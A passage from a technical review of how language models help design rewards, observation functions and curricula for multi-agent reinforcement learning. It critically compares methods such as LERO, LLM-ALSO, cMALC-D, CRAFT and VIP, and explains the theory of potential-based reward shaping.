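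The paper concludes that the two components together improve results by more than the sum of their separate effects. Only QMIX in Simple Spread clearly supports this, with a combined gain of 24 points against separate gains of 10.6 and 10. The table doesn't include variation between seeds, so the smaller differences are weak evidence. The paper's account of the four rounds also differs from the table, with MAPPO reaching 26 per cent in Simple Reference in the text and 36 per cent in the table.

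The paper's formula defines the observation function in terms of an agent's own observations and their history, but the published code for the best function from Simple Reference reads both agents' observations. For example, it gives each agent its partner's speed and the partner's distance and direction to a landmark inferred from the partner's goal colour. The native team had to pass such information through the communication channel. Part of the rise from 23 to 83 per cent with VDN may therefore come from the agents seeing more, rather than from a better reward or a clever feature. Giving the native team both agents' raw observations would have tested this.

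The trained policies depend on the extra features, so the observation function must also run after deployment. The function takes little compute, but the agents need a reliable link to exchange their observations at every step. This breaks the usual CTDE condition that each agent acts only on its own observations.

### How the three methods compare

| | LCA | LaRe | LERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model writes | rankings of states for each agent | code that calculates factors | reward code and observation code |
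| Model calls per task | 1,000 to 4,400, multiplied by the queries per pair | 6, plus repairs | about 24, plus any repairs |
| Extra policy-training runs | none | none | 12 |
| Protection against errors | repeated queries shrink inconsistent rewards | merged drafts, a test run and learned weights | trained teams show which candidates work |
| Still running at deployment | only the policies | only the policies | the policies and the observation code |

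LCA can't correct a mistake that the language model makes consistently, and LaRe can't restore a factor that the model left out. Testing during training, as LERO does, would reveal either problem if it lowered the team's score, but it would not show which agent received the wrong credit.

None of the three papers compares its method with a computed difference reward. This is a serious omission, because programmers could adapt many of the benchmark simulators to replay a single step. For a team of eight, Moghaddasi's calculation takes up to eight extra simulated steps for every real one, and it gives the immediate effect of an action without guesswork. A language model is more useful when the simulator cannot return to an earlier moment, or when an action's benefit comes too late for a one-step replay to show it.

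## Limiting the form of the shaping reward and revising it during training

A shaping reward can ruin training if it pays for something that the agents can repeat. Suppose that an agent earns 10 points once for finishing a task, and that it can also move back and forth between two places, A and B. Because B lies on the way to the goal, a designer adds a bonus of 2 for every arrival there. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that alternates between A and B forever arrives at B on every second step and collects

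2 + 2 × 0.9² + 2 × 0.9⁴ + … = 2 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 10.5

This is more than the agent would get from the task even if it could finish immediately, so a good learner will choose the loop. Training a team with the reward would expose the mistake, but restricting the reward's form can rule it out before any training.

### Paying for changes in a score

Potential-based shaping assigns each state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, and pays the agent the discounted change in that score at every step:

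F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Let Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 2. The shaping reward is then 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 1.8 for the step from A to B and 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2 for the step back. The second reward comes one step later and is discounted by 0.9, so the round trip totals 1.8 − 0.9 × 2 = 0, and the agent gains nothing by repeating it.

The same cancellation happens on any route. Over an episode of N steps, the potential of every state in between is added once and subtracted once, which leaves a discounted total of

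γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the episode continues forever and the potentials are bounded, the first term goes to zero. Every policy then loses the same amount, Φ(s₀), so the best policy without shaping is still the best with it. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved this for a single agent. It also showed the converse, that a shaping reward of any other form can make a worse policy optimal in some environment, so such a reward is safe only if the designer knows more about the environment.

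Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the theorem describe a simulated bicycle that learned to ride in circles because it received a reward for moving towards its goal and no penalty for moving away. With a shaping reward based on a potential, moving away would have subtracted as much reward as moving towards the goal had added.

Urgun and Gungor's validity envelope limits each shaping reward but not their total. Defining the rewards as differences between potentials limits the total as well. If a cook's potentials range from 0 to 0.5, the discounted total of its shaping rewards cannot exceed half a point.

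### From one agent to a team

Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, extended the theorem to several agents. They showed that shaping preserves the Nash equilibria, which are joint policies from which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. If the other agents' policies stay fixed, shaping shifts the return of each of an agent's policies by the same amount, so its best response doesn't change.

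The agents can have different potentials, so a designer can still reward two cooks for different things. The result is stronger when the whole team shares one task reward and one potential. Because of the cancellation, every joint policy's return then drops by the same amount, so the best joint policy also stays the best.

In 2014, Tumer and co-authors proposed Counterfactual as Potential, a method that defines a potential without knowledge of the task. Agent i's potential is the team's result without agent i, which is the term that a difference reward subtracts. This preserves the equilibria but requires a way to calculate or estimate that result.

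### What the theorems leave open

Neither theorem guarantees faster learning. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several standard learners, a fixed potential has the same effect as changing the initial value estimates. The potential can therefore give the learner a head start or, if poorly chosen, errors to unlearn. In tests on a simulated humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that the potential form sped up learning only marginally compared with ordinary shaping. The main advantage of the potential form was that results depended much less on the size of the shaping terms.

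Discounting can also make a sensible potential penalize progress. With γ = 0.99, a step that raises the potential from 10 to 10.05 gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × 10.05 − 10 ≈ −0.05. Standing still gives −0.1, so progress is still better, but the agent must try both to learn this because both are penalized.

The theorems also don't guarantee that a team will find the best of several equilibria. Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated this with a small game for two agents. The first agent chooses between a safe path worth 9 points and a risky one. On the risky path, the agents earn 10 points if they pick the same action and lose 10 if they pick different ones. Both the safe path and successful coordination are equilibria. The researchers trained pairs of agents 100 times with each of four rewards.

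| Shaping | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
| None | coordination for 10 points, 72% of the time |
| Potential that favours matching actions | coordination for 10 points, 100% of the time |
| Potential that favours different actions | the safe path for 9 points |
| Plain bonus for different actions | different actions, which lose 10 points |

The misleading potential drew the agents towards the penalty early in training, and they settled on the safe path and never on the best result. But it could not make the penalty itself attractive, because leaving that state subtracted the potential from their reward. The plain bonus could, because it gave the agents 10 points for entering the risky path and another 30 for choosing different actions. Failure was therefore worth 30 points in total, and successful coordination only 20.

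The end of an episode can break the guarantee. In a finite episode, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) does not shrink to zero, and it depends on where the agents finish. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. The first has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the second has no task reward and a potential of 1,000. From a starting potential of 0, the shaped rewards are 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ, so the agent prefers the second state whenever γ is above about 0.1.

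Grześ also showed that this can create a new equilibrium in Devlin and Kudenko's game. If the game stops as soon as the agents have chosen different actions, that state's potential is never subtracted from their reward, and a large enough potential makes failure worthwhile. Setting the potential of the last state to zero in every episode, including episodes that stop at a time limit, prevents this. Overcooked episodes, for example, can end after 400 steps with onions still in the pots. If those onions still counted toward the potential, the cooks could gain reward by filling pots that they had no time to empty.

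### Potentials that change during learning

A designer may want to reward exploration early in training and teamwork later. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) proved that the potential can change while the agents learn, as long as the software uses each state's potential from the time the agent visited it. Suppose an agent receives 1.8 for arriving at B, and the potential of B then falls from 2 to 0. The software must still subtract 2 when the agent leaves B. If it used the new value, the agent would keep the 1.8 and could again gain reward by moving in a loop. Even when calculated correctly, the shaping reward affects which actions the agents try, so a changing potential can still lead them to a different equilibrium.

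*LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive NPC Behavior in Multi-Agent Combat Games* (2026) gives the agents a strategy label and a matching shaping reward at the start of each episode, and cites the result on changing potentials to justify this. The shaping is meant to teach the agents to behave differently under each label, because the task reward gives them no reason to. But if the theorem's guarantee holds, the same policies are optimal under every label. Any lasting differences in behavior must then be between equally good policies, or exist because training stopped before the agents reached an optimal one.

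### LLM-ALSO: proposals tested against no change

Wu, Zheng and Xiong (2026), in *LLM-ALSO*, combine a restricted reward with repeated revision. The language model writes no code. It chooses the settings of a formula that people wrote for Level-Based Foraging, the food-collecting game:

F = β(γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)), where Φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w₆φ₆(s)

The strength β sets the size of the shaping reward. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, and each φ measures one aspect of foraging:

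- progress in collecting food;
- movement towards food that the agents can collect;
- exploration of the map;
- readiness to collect an item together;
- a balanced assignment of agents to food items;
- stable behaviour late in training.

In an invented example, β = 1, γ = 0.99, and the potential gives movement a weight of 0.6 and readiness a weight of 0.4. Two agents arrive beside an item that they must lift together, which raises the movement score from 0.8 to 1 and the readiness score from 0 to 1. The potential rises from 0.48 to 1, so the shaping reward for that step is 0.99 × 1 − 0.48 = 0.51. If one agent then moves away and both scores return to their earlier values, the shaping reward is 0.99 × 0.48 − 1 ≈ −0.52.

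The language model first acts as a critic. It reads the task scores and a summary of the team's behaviour, such as how much of the map the agents covered and how often they failed to collect an item, and diagnoses what is limiting the team's performance. It then acts as a generator, using the diagnosis to choose a strength, a set of weights and a mode. The mode is a general direction, such as "early discovery" or "collection readiness", that limits which weights make sense.

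A standard run lasts 2.05 million steps and proceeds as follows.

1. A team trains on the task reward alone, and the critic diagnoses its problems.
2. The generator proposes three rewards. A new team trains with each for 850,000 steps, and the results inform three more proposals.
3. The software selects one of the six rewards and continues from that team's checkpoint, a saved copy of the learner, at about 800,000 steps.
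4. At 1 million steps, training splits into branches that all start from the same checkpoint. One branch keeps the current reward and up to six others, proposed in two rounds of three, try new ones. Each runs for 300,000 steps.
5. A fixed rule chooses the winning branch, and training continues from the end of it.
6. The software repeats the test at 1.5 million steps.

The branch that keeps the current reward is the no-change control. Teams usually improve with more training, so a higher score after a revision is weak evidence by itself that the revision helped. The control shows how much the team would have improved without the revision.

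The rule scores each branch on the task reward alone:

S = 0.35 × recent average + 0.35 × average over the branch + 0.20 × final score + 0.10 × best score − 0.10 × (spike + spread)

The "spike" is the best score minus the recent average, and the "spread" is the standard deviation of the recent scores. Both penalise a branch that did well only briefly. The software adopts a new reward only if that reward's branch clearly beats the control.

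Wu and colleagues report the scores from one QMIX run on a 10 × 10 map.

| Branch | At 1 million steps | At 1.5 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.216 | 0.765 |
| New rewards, round 1 | 0.275, **0.383**, 0.254 | 0.627, 0.756, 0.767 |
| New rewards, round 2 | not reported | 0.686, 0.573, 0.570 |
| Decision | adopt the reward that scored 0.383 | keep the current reward |

All three new rewards beat the control at the first checkpoint. At the second, five of the six new rewards did worse than the control, and the other led by only 0.002, which counted as a tie under the rule. Adopting a new reward at every checkpoint without testing it would probably have harmed the team at the second.

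The control does not remove the effect of luck. If six new rewards made no difference, at least one would still outscore the single control six times out of seven, so the required margin matters, but the paper does not state it. Continuing from the winning branch also keeps that branch's policies, which may have improved through lucky exploration rather than because of the reward. Running seven branches with the same reward and continuing from the best one would have measured this effect.

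### Results in Level-Based Foraging

The experiments compare LLM-ALSO with three baselines in five settings. The first baseline uses only the sparse task reward. The second, "fixed shaping", uses the same formula as LLM-ALSO with one of three settings people chose in advance. In the third, "single model", one language model searches for a reward with the same initial budget as LLM-ALSO, and a new team trains with the chosen reward from start to finish. The table shows the average task return over training, where higher values mean faster or steadier learning. The ± values are standard deviations across seeds.

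| Setting | Learner | Sparse | Fixed shaping | Single model | LLM-ALSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8, 2 agents, 1 food | QMIX | 0.47 ± 0.02 | 0.47 ± 0.07 | 0.53 ± 0.06 | 0.83 ± 0.05 |
| | MAPPO | 0.89 ± 0.02 | 0.90 ± 0.02 | 0.89 ± 0.02 | 0.92 ± 0.03 |
| 8 × 8, 2 agents, 2 foods | QMIX | 0.53 ± 0.02 | 0.52 ± 0.03 | 0.55 ± 0.06 | 0.61 ± 0.08 |
| | MAPPO | 0.86 ± 0.05 | 0.87 ± 0.02 | 0.85 ± 0.02 | 0.86 ± 0.02 |
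| The same, with limited sight | QMIX | 0.68 ± 0.05 | 0.73 ± 0.04 | 0.75 ± 0.08 | 0.76 ± 0.02 |
| | MAPPO | 0.86 ± 0.05 | 0.87 ± 0.02 | 0.87 ± 0.04 | 0.90 ± 0.02 |
| 10 × 10, 2 agents, 1 food | QMIX | 0.23 ± 0.01 | 0.20 ± 0.02 | 0.25 ± 0.05 | 0.32 ± 0.00 |
| | MAPPO | 0.84 ± 0.03 | 0.91 ± 0.00 | 0.93 ± 0.03 | 0.96 ± 0.00 |
| 15 × 15, 3 agents, 4 foods | QMIX | 0.03 ± 0.01 | 0.03 ± 0.00 | 0.02 ± 0.01 | 0.04 ± 0.02 |
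| | MAPPO | 0.42 ± 0.10 | 0.55 ± 0.05 | 0.58 ± 0.03 | 0.72 ± 0.04 |

LLM-ALSO has the highest average in nine of the ten rows, and fixed shaping leads by 0.01 in the remaining row. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between seeds. Wu and colleagues do not state how many seeds they used, so the close results are hard to judge.

The best evidence comes from MAPPO on the largest map, where LLM-ALSO averaged 0.72 against 0.58 for the single model and reached a peak return of 0.98 against 0.85. These gaps are several times the standard deviations, so they would be convincing even with three seeds. This was also the only setting trained for longer, at 10 million steps. QMIX trained for 2.05 million steps on the same map and hardly learned with any reward. Its peak return with LLM-ALSO was only 0.10.

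In the three 8 × 8 settings, every method reached a peak return of 1.00 with both learners, so the shaping affected only how quickly or steadily the teams learned. QMIX's gain in the first row, from 0.53 to 0.83, is much larger than any of its other gains, and the paper does not explain it.

The single model's reward beat fixed shaping by at most 0.06 in any row and did slightly worse in three rows. Using a language model to choose one reward was therefore little better than choosing among three settings written by people. Most of LLM-ALSO's advantage must come from its other features, such as the revisions or the selection among branches.

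Another experiment replaced the critic and generator with a single model but kept the branches and the rule. With QMIX on the 10 × 10 map, this version averaged 0.26 and peaked at 0.94, while the full system averaged 0.32 and peaked at 0.95. Separating the roles may help a team learn sooner, but it made almost no difference to the peak. The experiment covered only this setting, which the researchers chose because later revisions mattered there.

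### The cost of the discarded branches

The published budgets make it possible to estimate the training behind one standard run.

| Purpose | Million steps |
|---|---|
| Diagnostic run on the task reward | 2.05 |
| Six initial candidates | 5.10 |
| Fourteen branches, including two controls | 4.20 |
| Remaining parts of the main run | 0.65 |
| Reference run that keeps the initial reward | 1.25 |
| Total | 13.25 |

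LLM-ALSO discards twelve of its fourteen branches, which together use 3.6 million training steps, more than the whole final run. In all, it trains for about 6.5 times as long as the sparse baseline. By the same calculation, the 10-million-step version needs about 40 million steps. Language model calls add little computation, since each run makes only about a dozen if each role makes one call in each round of proposals.

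Wu and colleagues gave every method the same length of final run but not the same total training. With QMIX on the 10 × 10 map, the sparse baseline peaked at 0.85 after 2.05 million steps, and it might have reached LLM-ALSO's 0.95 if it had trained for 13 million. A user with a fixed amount of computing needs a comparison at equal total training.

### Does LLM-ALSO keep the guarantee?

LLM-ALSO's potential can depend on a memory of the episode, including the regions the agents have visited, their recent failed attempts and which agent is heading for which food. Wu and colleagues state that, because of this memory, they do not assume the standard guarantee. They call their reward "PBRS-style", where PBRS stands for potential-based reward shaping.

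That caution is justified, although shaping rewards that depend on memory can still cancel. They add up to a constant if the software treats the memory as part of the state, keeps each potential as it was at the time of the visit and sets the last one to zero. The paper does not mention setting the last potential to zero. Memory also causes a practical problem if the learner cannot observe it, because the same move in the same visible situation may earn a reward in one episode and a penalty in another.

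### Free-form code or a restricted formula

A restricted formula makes the language model's mistakes less harmful. The generator cannot write code that crashes or invent a bonus that agents can collect endlessly, and an engineer can read its whole proposal as a few numbers. However, it can use only components that people have already written. *GARDEN*'s model, which wrote free-form code, found an unused pot in a kitchen and added routes around walls to its reward. LLM-ALSO's generator could have done this only with existing components for it. People must also write new components for every new kind of task, so much of the manual design work remains.

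Such a small search may not need a language model. An ordinary optimisation program can also choose six weights and a strength, and the branches would test its proposals in the same way. The paper does not compare the language model with random or numerical search, so its results are better evidence for testing revisions against a control than for having a language model propose them.

One compromise is to let the model write Φ as free-form code and have fixed software calculate γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Φ could then depend on anything in the state, such as distances around walls, and the software would handle the end of the episode correctly. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) also seeks to automate the design of potentials, using a model that can interpret images.

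Software can also convert some existing bonuses into the safe form. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) did this for rewards that encourage exploration. In two small single-agent environments, the conversion kept the agent from settling on a poor policy and sometimes sped up training.

Even a perfect potential cannot correct a flawed task reward. If the task reward ignores collisions between robots, the same policies remain optimal under potential-based shaping, even if they cause collisions, whereas free-form code could add a lasting penalty. The theorems also describe optimal policies, which real teams seldom reach, so a free-form reward that slightly changes the goal might still produce a better team after 2 million training steps. Urgun and Gungor did not test potential-based rewards, and Wu and colleagues did not test free-form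 code, so their studies don't show which form works better.

Free-form reward code is reasonable when the task score captures everything that matters and testing takes little compute, because the tests will expose most bad rewards. The potential-based form is more valuable when training runs take a lot of compute or the tests might miss a loop that agents can repeat to collect shaping reward.

### What a change of reward does to the learner

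Changing the reward during training does not require a language model. Carroll and colleagues faded their shaping rewards to zero. Any change, however, makes some of what the agents have learned out of date. With potential-based shaping, a policy's value in state s is V(s) − Φ(s), where V(s) is its value under the task reward alone and Φ(s) is the potential. If V(s) is 5 and a revision lowers the potential from 2 to 0.5, the correct shaped value rises from 3 to 4.5. The critic must relearn its estimates for every state, and until then its errors mislead the policies' training. A programmer could instead add the known difference in potential to the critic's estimates, but there is no such simple correction when the reward is free-form code.

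Revising the reward causes an additional problem for QMIX, which learns from stored episodes. In these experiments it stored up to 5,000, and rewards calculated before a revision would be wrong afterwards. The software would have to recalculate them or delete the old episodes, and the paper does not state whether it did either. MAPPO learns from recent experience, so it soon stops using old rewards.

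This disruption makes the branch results harder to interpret, because a short branch favours changes that help immediately. The five revisions that did worse than the control at 1.5 million steps may have been bad rewards, or good rewards that needed more than 300,000 steps to improve performance.

A changing reward is also harder to reuse. *GARDEN* could freeze one program and use it to train ten new teams on new scenarios. LLM-ALSO produces a trained team and a sequence of rewards chosen for that team's difficulties, and a team trained with another seed may need a different sequence. MAESTRO, which restricts the model to reward templates, also revises its reward during training.

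These drawbacks are worth accepting only if revising the reward works better than keeping a good fixed one. LLM-ALSO's reference run could test this directly, because it starts from the same checkpoint as the main run and keeps the initial reward to the end. Wu and colleagues do not report the reference run's final scores.

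## Generating curricula and training environments

A language model can also change the tasks on which a team practises. It can do this at three levels.

- It can choose settings for an existing simulator, such as the top speed of the cars in a traffic simulation. Any proposal within the permitted ranges will run, but the model can vary only what a programmer has exposed as a setting.
- It can split a long task into ordered subtasks, such as gripping a pot before lifting it. Each subtask then needs its own reward or test of success.
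- It can write new scenarios or the code of the simulator itself. This allows the most variety and needs the most checking, because a generated game may crash, end at the wrong moment or be impossible to win.

Researchers automated curriculum design long before language models could help, so a curriculum generated by a language model has to outperform those from older methods, as well as training without a curriculum.

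### Curricula without a language model

A team learns most from a task when it sometimes succeeds. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the team succeeds with probability p, the variance of the return is p(1 − p). This variance is largest, at 0.25, when the team succeeds half the time. It is zero when the team always fails or always succeeds, and the learner then cannot tell which behaviour was better.

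The simplest way to provide such tasks is a hand-made schedule, which might start with two robots and add another whenever the team succeeds in 80 per cent of episodes. The designer has to guess the right order and pace. Domain randomisation avoids this guess by drawing new settings at random throughout training, but some training time then goes to tasks that are far too easy or too hard.

Other methods follow learning progress. Yeo, Weerakoon and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Adaptive Environment Generation for Training Embodied Agents*, cite work from 2021 that chose tasks in Minecraft by how fast the agent's chance of success was changing. A task whose success rate has just risen from 20 to 35 per cent gets more practice than one stuck at 0 or 100. Self-Paced Context Evaluation (SPACE) uses the critic's estimates instead. It gives each context c the score

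V_t(s₀, c) − V_(t−1)(s₀, c)

where V_t(s₀, c) is the return that the critic expects from the starting state s₀ after t training steps. SPACE then trains on the contexts with the highest scores.

Regret-based environment design looks for tasks on which the agent falls furthest short of what is possible:

regret(π, c) = max over π′ of J_c(π′) − J_c(π)

Here J_c is the expected return in context c. Regret is zero on a task where every policy scores zero, and also on a task the agent has mastered. Since the best possible return is usually unknown, practical methods use rougher estimates of whether the agent can still learn from a task. Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) replays past scenarios in which the critic's predictions were most wrong, and ACCEL makes small random changes to such scenarios. *Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs* (Pantè,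 Fanti and Capobianco, 2026) notes that these estimates can favour tasks that are too hard.

In 2023, Samvelyan and co-authors extended regret-based design to several agents with MAESTRO, a method unrelated to Wu's traffic system of the same name. Pantè and colleagues point out that Samvelyan's method works only for two opponents in a zero-sum game, so it cannot design tasks for a cooperative team.

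Satheesh, Powell and Wei (2025) note in *cMALC-D* that the critic's estimates are noisy early in training and become less reliable when each agent in a team sees only part of the situation and its teammates keep changing. They therefore ask a language model to judge the team's progress from its actual results instead.

### Choosing traffic conditions with cMALC-D

Satheesh and colleagues train traffic signals with MAPPO on three simulated road networks, two in Jinan with 3 and 12 signals and one in Hangzhou with 16. A context is nine numbers describing the vehicles: their length and width, their maximum and usual acceleration and braking, their top speed, the minimum gap between them, and the time gap that drivers keep. The roads, routes and reward stay the same. The curriculum repeats four steps.

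1. The team trains on the current context, and software records its performance.
2. The language model receives a window of the three most recent contexts with their results. The prompt asks which combinations worked, what weaknesses remain and how the next context should develop.
3. The model answers with one or two sentences of analysis and nine new values within fixed limits.
4. Software compares the proposal with the recent contexts. If more than three proposals in a row have been similar, it blends the latest one with a context drawn at random from the whole history.

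The blend is a plain average:

c_next = 0.5 · c_past + 0.5 · c_proposed

If the model proposes a top speed of 14 metres per second and the old context used 6, the team trains with 10. Blending interrupts a run of near-identical contexts without a sudden jump. It also brings back conditions from earlier in training, but it cannot produce values outside the range between the two contexts it averages.

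The rule may trigger blending at every fourth proposal, whether or not the curriculum has stagnated. A proposal counts as similar when a similarity score reaches 0.1, but Satheesh and colleagues do not define the score. If the software applies cosine similarity, a common choice, to the raw values, every pair of contexts within the permitted ranges would score above 0.1.

The language model is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is small enough to run on older consumer graphics cards. Using it required two such cards instead of one and hardly changed the training time.

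After training, Satheesh and colleagues tested each team on ten new random contexts, with five episodes of extra training in each. The table shows the average test reward over five seeds, with standard deviations.

| Curriculum | Jinan, 3 signals | Jinan, 12 signals | Hangzhou, 16 signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.56 ± 0.46 | 115.77 ± 2.44 | 164.04 ± 2.68 |
| Domain randomisation | 27.55 ± 0.41 | 112.38 ± 1.52 | 168.53 ± 1.44 |
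| PLR | 27.61 ± 0.44 | 111.98 ± 1.74 | 171.85 ± 1.02 |
| ACCEL | 26.55 ± 0.45 | 110.28 ± 1.60 | 171.07 ± 1.17 |
| SPACE | 26.89 ± 0.43 | 114.47 ± 1.64 | 172.90 ± 1.05 |
| cMALC-D | 29.01 ± 0.32 | 116.57 ± 1.53 | 172.87 ± 1.03 |

The language model's curriculum clearly performed best only in the smallest network. In Hangzhou it matched SPACE, which relies on the kind of critic estimate that Satheesh and colleagues consider unreliable. In the larger Jinan network, its result was within one standard deviation of the result from training with no curriculum.

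Even in the smallest network, where cMALC-D won, it barely reduced average delay, from 728 without a curriculum to 719, and both figures have a standard deviation of about 37. The reward in these experiments counts only the time that vehicles spend moving and gives no weight to waiting.

The method's main strength is consistency. It came first or nearly first in every network, while each alternative did badly in at least one. Training without a curriculum came last in Hangzhou, and SPACE caused the longest delays in the small Jinan network. A city without the resources to compare several curricula might reasonably prefer the more consistent method, although three networks are limited evidence of consistency.

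Satheesh and colleagues also tested the method without blending. In the larger Jinan network, test reward then often declined as training went on. Another version blended at random, with a probability of 10 per cent, and its reward dropped sharply late in training in Hangzhou. Blending when proposals were similar worked best, which suggests that the language model does not generate good curricula on its own.

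Nobody tested the same blending with contexts from a random generator, so the gains over domain randomisation could come from gradual change rather than from the model's knowledge of traffic. Satheesh and colleagues see correlations between settings as signs of such knowledge, such as the correlation of 0.71 between top speed and minimum gap in one curriculum. Faster cars do need more space, but any two settings that drift slowly in the same direction will correlate, even if the model generated each one independently.

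### Building a skill in stages with CRAFT

*CRAFT* uses a language model to design training stages for teams of robots. The model is prompted not to change the starting positions, the number of robots or the environment, so the stages differ only in what the robots are rewarded for.

GPT-4o first writes three candidate curricula. Given a second prompt, it then combines them into one curriculum of at most five stages, the last of which must match the final goal. For a task in which two robot arms must lift a pot, one candidate split the lift into two heights, but its first stage only brought each gripper close to its handle. Another candidate's first stage also required the gripper to turn to the right angle, but that candidate did not split the lift. Merging lets the model keep the better definition of each stage and reduces the risk of relying on one poor answer. Each stage must refer to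 quantities that the simulator can measure, such as the distance from gripper to handle.

For each stage, GPT-4o writes a reward for the whole team, and MAPPO trains a policy that the robots share. A second model, o4-mini, judges from snapshots and recorded positions whether the stage succeeded. If it didn't, o4-mini uses the learning curves of the reward's components to suggest changes.

In one stage, the arms had to raise the pot by 5 centimetres and failed. The reward for lifting depended on the square of the height, and 0.05 squared is only 0.0025. The model advised removing the square, increasing the weight on lifting and reducing the weight on balance, and the next policy raised the pot far enough. After three unsuccessful revisions, *CRAFT* moves on with the best policy it has.

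Each new stage starts from the previous policy. The software makes the agents' actions more random again so that they explore. It also gives the critic new random weights to discard estimates based on the old reward.

The experiments use three tasks. In Gate, two four-legged robots must pass through a narrow gap without colliding. In Seesaw, one robot steadies a seesaw while the other climbs it to reach a platform. In Lift, two arms must raise a pot by more than 10 centimetres without tilting it beyond 30 degrees. One baseline, CurricuLLM, writes stages and rewards but never revises the rewards. The table gives success rates in per cent.

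| Training | Gate | Seesaw | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator's own reward, no stages | 0.6 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| CRAFT's final reward, no stages | 15.0 | 24.7 | 8.0 |
| Eureka, no stages | 83.3 | 15.0 | 41.3 |
| CurricuLLM, no reward revision | 27.8 | 21.8 | 25.3 |
| CRAFT | 78.3 | 59.3 | 94.7 |

The second row is the best evidence for training in stages, because it shows results for CRAFT's final reward without the stages that led to it. Success fell in all three tasks, and in Lift it fell from 94.7 to 8 per cent.

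Stages are not always necessary. On Gate, Eureka searched for a single reward for the whole task and did slightly better than CRAFT. In another experiment on Gate, CRAFT's method of revising rewards reached about 60 per cent without stages. Passing through a gap is a short task, whereas Seesaw and Lift need several skills in a fixed order.

These percentages overstate average performance because they include only the best three of five trials for each method. Two of CRAFT's five Seesaw trials never succeeded, so its average over all five was about 36 per cent. One of its Lift trials also never succeeded, which puts the five-trial average between 57 and 76 per cent. Eureka's five Lift trials averaged 29 per cent, so CRAFT still leads on that task.

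CRAFT may also have trained more policies than Eureka. Its five stages, with up to four rewards each, can require 20 training runs, while Eureka had nine, a number meant to give both methods the same budget.

A policy from the Gate task also worked on two real robots, a Unitree Go2 and a Unitree Go1, with no further training. They passed through the gate in 13 of 20 attempts, so the true success rate is plausibly between about 43 and 82 per cent. The robots chose their actions separately, but a motion-capture system gave each one both robots' positions. The experimenters also had to rescale the speed commands for the Go1, which hardly moved when the commanded speed was low. No other method was tested on the robots, so the test doesn't show whether the curriculum improved transfer.

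In a check of 35 recordings of the final tasks, the image model accepted none of the failures but rejected 5 of the 12 successes. Wrongly rejecting a good policy leads to extra training, while wrongly accepting a bad one would start the next stage without a skill it builds on. The check did not cover the intermediate stages, where the model makes most of its judgments.

STAR-MARL (2026) also starts from a known final task. Pantè and colleagues describe it as using a language model to generate trees of subtasks for a multi-agent team. A tree could put independent skills on separate branches, which a single sequence like CRAFT's cannot do.

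### Choosing the next battle from a video

CRAFT's judge relied more on recorded positions than on images, so it was unclear whether looking at a team adds anything. Pantè and colleagues tested this in July 2026 with Visual Inspection of Policies (VIP), in which a model watches the team and chooses its next task.

The tasks come from the original StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge. Each combines a map, which fixes the units on both sides, with a difficulty from 1 to 10 for the computer-controlled opponent. After each stage of training, VideoLLaMa2-7B, a small model that can interpret video, receives a recording of one battle, the win rate and a list of earlier tasks. It then outputs the name of the task it predicts will help most. If the name is invalid, software replaces it with the most similar valid one. A curriculum has 16 tasks, and MAPPO trains the team for 10 million steps on each. Choosing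 the tasks takes about 1 per cent of the computing time.

One battle illustrates why video might help. The team outnumbered its one remaining opponent but still lost. The win rate was zero, which on its own suggests that the task was too hard. VIP kept the team on the same task, and the win rate rose to about 80 per cent.

For the final test, Pantè and colleagues trained each team for another 10 million steps on each of three maps that no curriculum had used. The table shows win rates in per cent, with 95 per cent confidence intervals over five seeds. In the map names, "m" stands for marines, "s" for stalkers and "z" for zealots.

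| Earlier training | 10m vs 11m | 3s vs 4z | 3s5z |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 ± 36 | 4 ± 0 | 16 ± 36 |
| Random tasks | 49 ± 14 | 0 ± 0 | 59 ± 9 |
| VIP without video | 51 ± 18 | 0 ± 0 | 21 ± 30 |
| PLR, better of two versions | 4 ± 6 | 0 ± 0 | 3 ± 5 |
| VIP | 53 ± 22 | 84 ± 16 | 76 ± 20 |

VIP's success with three stalkers against four zealots is striking because no other method in the table won more than 4 per cent of those battles. Its lead over random tasks on 3s5z is less certain because the intervals overlap. On the marine map, VIP did no better than random tasks, but it had far less practice with marines, which appeared in only one task of each VIP curriculum, compared with about 70 per cent of the randomly chosen tasks.

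Without video, the same model's curriculum did much worse than a random one on 3s5z (21 per cent compared with 59 per cent). A language model given little information about the team can therefore choose worse tasks than random selection would.

That version received only the win rate and the list of earlier tasks. In the battle that the team narrowly lost, a count of surviving enemies would have shown how close the team came to winning. The experiment shows that video is better than a win rate, but a fuller written report, like the statistics that other methods give their models, might have worked just as well and would not need a model that can interpret video.

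Pantè and colleagues also compared VIP with MAPPO run with the best published learning settings for each map. Without a curriculum, MAPPO beat VIP on two of the three maps and matched it on the other. Finding those settings required about 1,700 training runs per map, as Pantè and colleagues point out, so VIP would have the advantage on a new task. For these maps, however, the settings are already public, and a single MAPPO run takes 10 million steps, while a VIP team needs 170 million for its curriculum and final training.

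### Writing complete training environments

A model that chooses from a list of maps cannot create a scenario that isn't on the list. Two systems let a model write whole games, but both train a single agent. They provide evidence that a model can write a working environment that an agent can learn from, but not that this extends to tasks that require cooperation.

Truong, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *PlayTrain*, go from an idea to a trained agent in four steps.

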